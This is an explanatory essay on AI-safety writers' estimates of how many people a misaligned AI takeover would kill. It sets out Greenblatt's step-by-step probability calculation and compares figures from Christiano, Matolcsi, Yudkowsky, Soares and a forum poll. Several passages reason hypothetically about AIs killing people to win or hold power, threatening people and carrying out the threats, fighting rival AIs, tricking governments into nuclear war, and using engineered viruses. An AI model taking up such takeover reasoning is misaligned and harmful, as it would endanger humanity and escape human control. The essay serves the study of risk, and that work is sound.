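Some people might die before any of these bargains could begin. Greenblatt expects that killing many people may sometimes make a takeover more likely to succeed, or make it easier to hold on to power afterwards. Suppose killing a billion people raises an AI's chance of winning from 60% to 61%. For an AI with linear returns, that extra percentage point is worth 1% of the universe, about 600 million times what it would lose by delaying a month to keep everyone alive.

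Weaker AIs are more dangerous in this respect. A very powerful AI might disarm humanity without hurting many people, but a weak one may only be able to make itself safe from humans by killing them. Christiano also expects that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Fighting between AIs also creates pressure to kill people, because an AI that could lose everything to an equal can't risk giving up even a small military advantage.

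Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs makes it much more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might well be too weak to succeed. Survivors could learn from the failed attempt and stop building dangerous AIs, but it might already have killed a great many people.

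An AI also has reasons to limit the killing. It needs workers at first, and Greenblatt mentions that it may want human allies for some time.

A later buyer can't undo these deaths unless somebody scanned the victims' brains first, and an AI fighting for control may not have time to do that. Greenblatt points out that measures that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still save people from earlier, failed attempts.

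## What probabilities people give, and how they reach them

Nobody has data on how a misaligned AI would treat people after a takeover, so every probability in this debate is a judgement. Most people give only a final figure, but Greenblatt also gives the steps behind his, so readers can change one of his guesses and see how much the final figure changes.

### Greenblatt's calculation

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation. An expected 50% is an average over possible outcomes, so it could mean that half of humanity is sure to die, or that there is an even chance of everybody dying or nobody. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he sets aside complications from the possibility that this world is a simulation.

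People could die from the AI's industrial expansion, from an AI that actively wants to kill or alter them, or from the violence of the takeover itself. Greenblatt works out the danger from industry in most detail:

1. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85%, counting both its own values and payment from others.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing a rival or never gets round to acting on it. The chance that humans have enough protection is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%.
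3. He thinks there is a 30% chance of a large motive, which would probably overcome those obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The chance of enough protection rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, and industry kills a large fraction of people in the other 28% of cases.
4. Some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth, so he reduces the 28% to about 25%.

He assigns 15 of those 25 percentage points to everyone dying. His expected deaths from industry are therefore 15% from extinction, about 7% from the other cases in which many people die, and about 7% from cases in which fewer people die.

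| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or alter humans | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |

Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50% of people. About half of these deaths come from extinction, and the rest from outcomes where some people survive.

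### Which guesses matter most

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he divides the 25% for industry between extinction and lesser disasters. His figures roughly fit a simple reading, in which industry kills everyone if the AI has no motive to spare people (15%), and kills most people if its motive is too weak (0.85 × 0.15, or 13%, before the reduction for AIs that don't want rapid growth). The table below uses that reading and treats the three causes as independent, which makes the starting figure for extinction 22% instead of 25%.

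| Change to Greenblatt's guesses | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| The chance of any motive to spare humans falls from 85% to 50% | 54% | 71% |
| The chance that a small motive isn't enough rises from 15% to 50% | 22% | 60% |
| The takeover itself kills 50% of people on average instead of 25% | 22% | 67% |

The risk of extinction depends mainly on whether the AI has any motive to spare humans. Expected deaths depend almost as much on how violent the takeover is as on that motive. Even if the AI certainly had a small motive to spare humans, expected deaths would fall only to about 42%, because a small motive wouldn't stop it from killing people to win.

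Later, in the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimated the chances of two possible sources of such a motive. He gave a 35% chance that the AI would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that it would spend that much because of trade, provided that it cared about acausal trade and nobody was offering more for some other outcome. If those conditions always held and the two sources were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. If the conditions held only half the time, that chance would be 59%, and the chance of extinction in the simple version above would be 46%.

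The two sources aren't independent either. Greenblatt said he would expect less from both trade and the AI's own kindness if he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans. In the same discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

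### Why other people's figures differ

A reader of the Redwood Research notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but reached a very different result. The reader gave a 1% chance that training would leave the AI with a suitable concern for humans, a 1% chance of rescue through trade with other branches of history, and a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens would save humans. The reader put the combined chance from all the motives at no more than 10–15%. With 15% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, the simple version of his calculation gives an 86% chance of extinction.

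Another commenter thought that nobody should put the chance of the AI sparing people out of kindness above about 25%, or for trade above 50%. The commenter would have put the chance for trade below 1% if not for the possibility of having misunderstood the whole problem. Potential buyers might want many different things, including untouched stored copies of people, so the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI to preserve humans in the way humans would choose. Greenblatt answered that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as being killed.

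They also disagreed about which outcomes count as death. The commenter expected that an AI with a slight motive to spare people would store or upload them, and thought most people today would regard this as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt thought an AI that cared about people's preferences would keep their bodies alive, because this takes few extra resources. He said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

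Greenblatt's figure of 25% for deaths during the takeover relies partly on an analogy with coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several Redwood Research commenters thought the analogy weak. Coup leaders want living people to rule and may fear sanctions if they commit mass murder, but an AI might have neither reason to spare people. One commenter suggested that an AI with enough robots to rebuild might find it easiest to trick governments into a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter then accepted that their information was out of date. An AI could still use other weapons, such as an engineered virus, and Greenblatt's guess about nuclear war is of little use in estimating how many people those would kill.

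In 2026 a critic of Greenblatt's estimate argued that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. The critic compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

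This critic gave a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in captivity, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The critic then put expected deaths given a takeover at around 89% of people. That figure follows if "takeover" covers only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%. If a tenth of the outcomes in which fewer than 1% die were also takeovers, expected deaths would be about 76%. An estimate that leaves out takeovers with few or no deaths doesn't measure how likely people are to survive a takeover.

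### Different events with similar names

In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. He complained that the essay did a bad job of explaining why it wasn't more like 1%. That year he said on a podcast that the chance of a takeover that left many or most humans dead was 10–20%. He also mentioned something like a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put that figure in its headline.

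To clear up the confusion, Christiano then gave separate figures for different events. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The first two figures imply a 50% chance that most humans die if AI takes over, which matches his earlier comment. The 46% includes takeovers that leave most people alive and disasters that involve no takeover. He warned that his answers varied from day to day and that readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures".

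Greenblatt has lowered his estimate of how likely an AI that took over would be to kill more than 99% of people. In the comments on Soares's essay, he first put it at 50%, with a two-thirds chance that the AI would then kill everyone, which implies about a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, he replied that he felt more like a third that day. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that the AI would kill more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

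In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi concludes that his argument about simulations is a strong case against putting the chance that the AI kills literally everyone above 80%, though he gives no estimate of his own. He thinks this holds unless humanity's chance of solving alignment is astronomically low. His argument doesn't rule out billions of deaths while the AI is taking power, so someone could accept it and still expect most people to die.

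Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if any group built superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques, a warning from their book quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. Their claim is conditional on building superintelligence rather than on a takeover, so it covers both the takeover and what happens afterwards. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes to Yudkowsky a probability of more than 98% for the takeover alone. If the chance of takeover were 98% and the chance of extinction after a takeover were 25%, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance that everyone dies would be only about 25%.

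*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which opened on the EA Forum at the end of December 2025, asked about the consequences of AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at about the human level. The median probability was 15% both for mass loss of life (12 people answered) and for humans losing power without mass loss of life (at most seven answered). Far too few people answered to represent any larger group, and the question about mass loss of life didn't require the AI to have taken over.

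| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | AI takeover | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover leaves many or most people dead | None | 10–20% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Over 99% of people die | AI takeover | 50%, then about a third |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Everyone dies | AI takeover | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, later edit | Over half of people die | AI takeover | 40% |
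| Greenblatt, later edit | Over 99% of people die | AI takeover | 20% |
| Matolcsi, 2024 | The AI kills everyone | AI takeover | No more than 80% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction | AI takeover | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of people who die | AI takeover | About 50% |
| Greenblatt's reader | The AI has a motive to spare humans | AI takeover | At most 10–15% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | Nearly certain |
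| EA Forum poll, December 2025 | Mass loss of life | Someone builds AGI | Median 15% |
| Greenblatt's critic, 2026 | Average share of people who die | AI takeover | About 89% |

These writers can't check their most important guesses, such as how often an AI would care slightly about its makers or whether any aliens would trade for humans. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on the question. The estimates still help show where the writers disagree, but two estimates that agree are weak evidence that either is right, because most of the writers had read the same few arguments and often each other's estimates.

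### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

The dispute over this phrase began in 2023, when Yudkowsky was saying on podcasts that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that saying this while believing it false would be deceptive rhetoric, because it could scare people into worrying more about AI. The commenter compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill 100% of humans. The commenter thought Soares should check the claim as carefully as he would an inconvenient one, because it helped win support for a cause he favoured on other grounds.

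Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he meant it would survive only in the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also didn't think he needed to mention every exotic way in which people might live again. He noted that most people profess belief in an afterlife, but they warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. The commenter answered that survivors with a small share of resources needn't be confined to the Solar System or limited to primitive technology, since an AI could let them avoid both at little loss to itself.

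The comparison with an afterlife suits people whom aliens might revive from scans millions of years later, but it works badly for people the AI keeps alive by leaving them on Earth or moving them into shelters. Greenblatt and Christiano think Soares underrates this second outcome.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (2025), Soares defends speaking plainly about the danger of extinction. He and Yudkowsky think people are good at noticing when campaigners hide their real worry behind job losses or bioterrorism, and Soares reports that elected officials have often responded well when he talks openly about superintelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who wants them to hide their belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. On the same principle, someone who expects a powerless remnant of humanity to survive would have to say that instead.

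Matolcsi thinks campaigners can truthfully say that people's children have a fairly large chance of dying in disasters caused by AI. But he would rather they emphasised the risk of takeover, because that claim is easier to justify and most people already dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them. Survival might not reassure everyone. One of Greenblatt's readers guessed that many people, including religious people who expect their souls to live on, would find being uploaded and traded to an alien zoo more frightening than death.

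Greenblatt thinks the disagreement should change few decisions. On typical views, he says, it shouldn't matter much whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or gives extinction a 10% or 90% chance. If there is a 20% chance of takeover, expected deaths are about 400 million at the 25% death rate and 1.4 billion at 90%, and either would justify a great effort to prevent a takeover. Christiano similarly calls the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

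The difference matters more to someone who thinks life under AI rule could be good. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question about what doom means didn't count a loss of human power as doom. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass deaths and a 60% chance that humans would lose power without mass deaths. They would accept developing AGI even if the chance of doom approached 80%, as long as most of that was fairly mild disempowerment and developers paused once they reached AGI. That position would be very hard to defend if they came to believe that a takeover would usually kill everyone.
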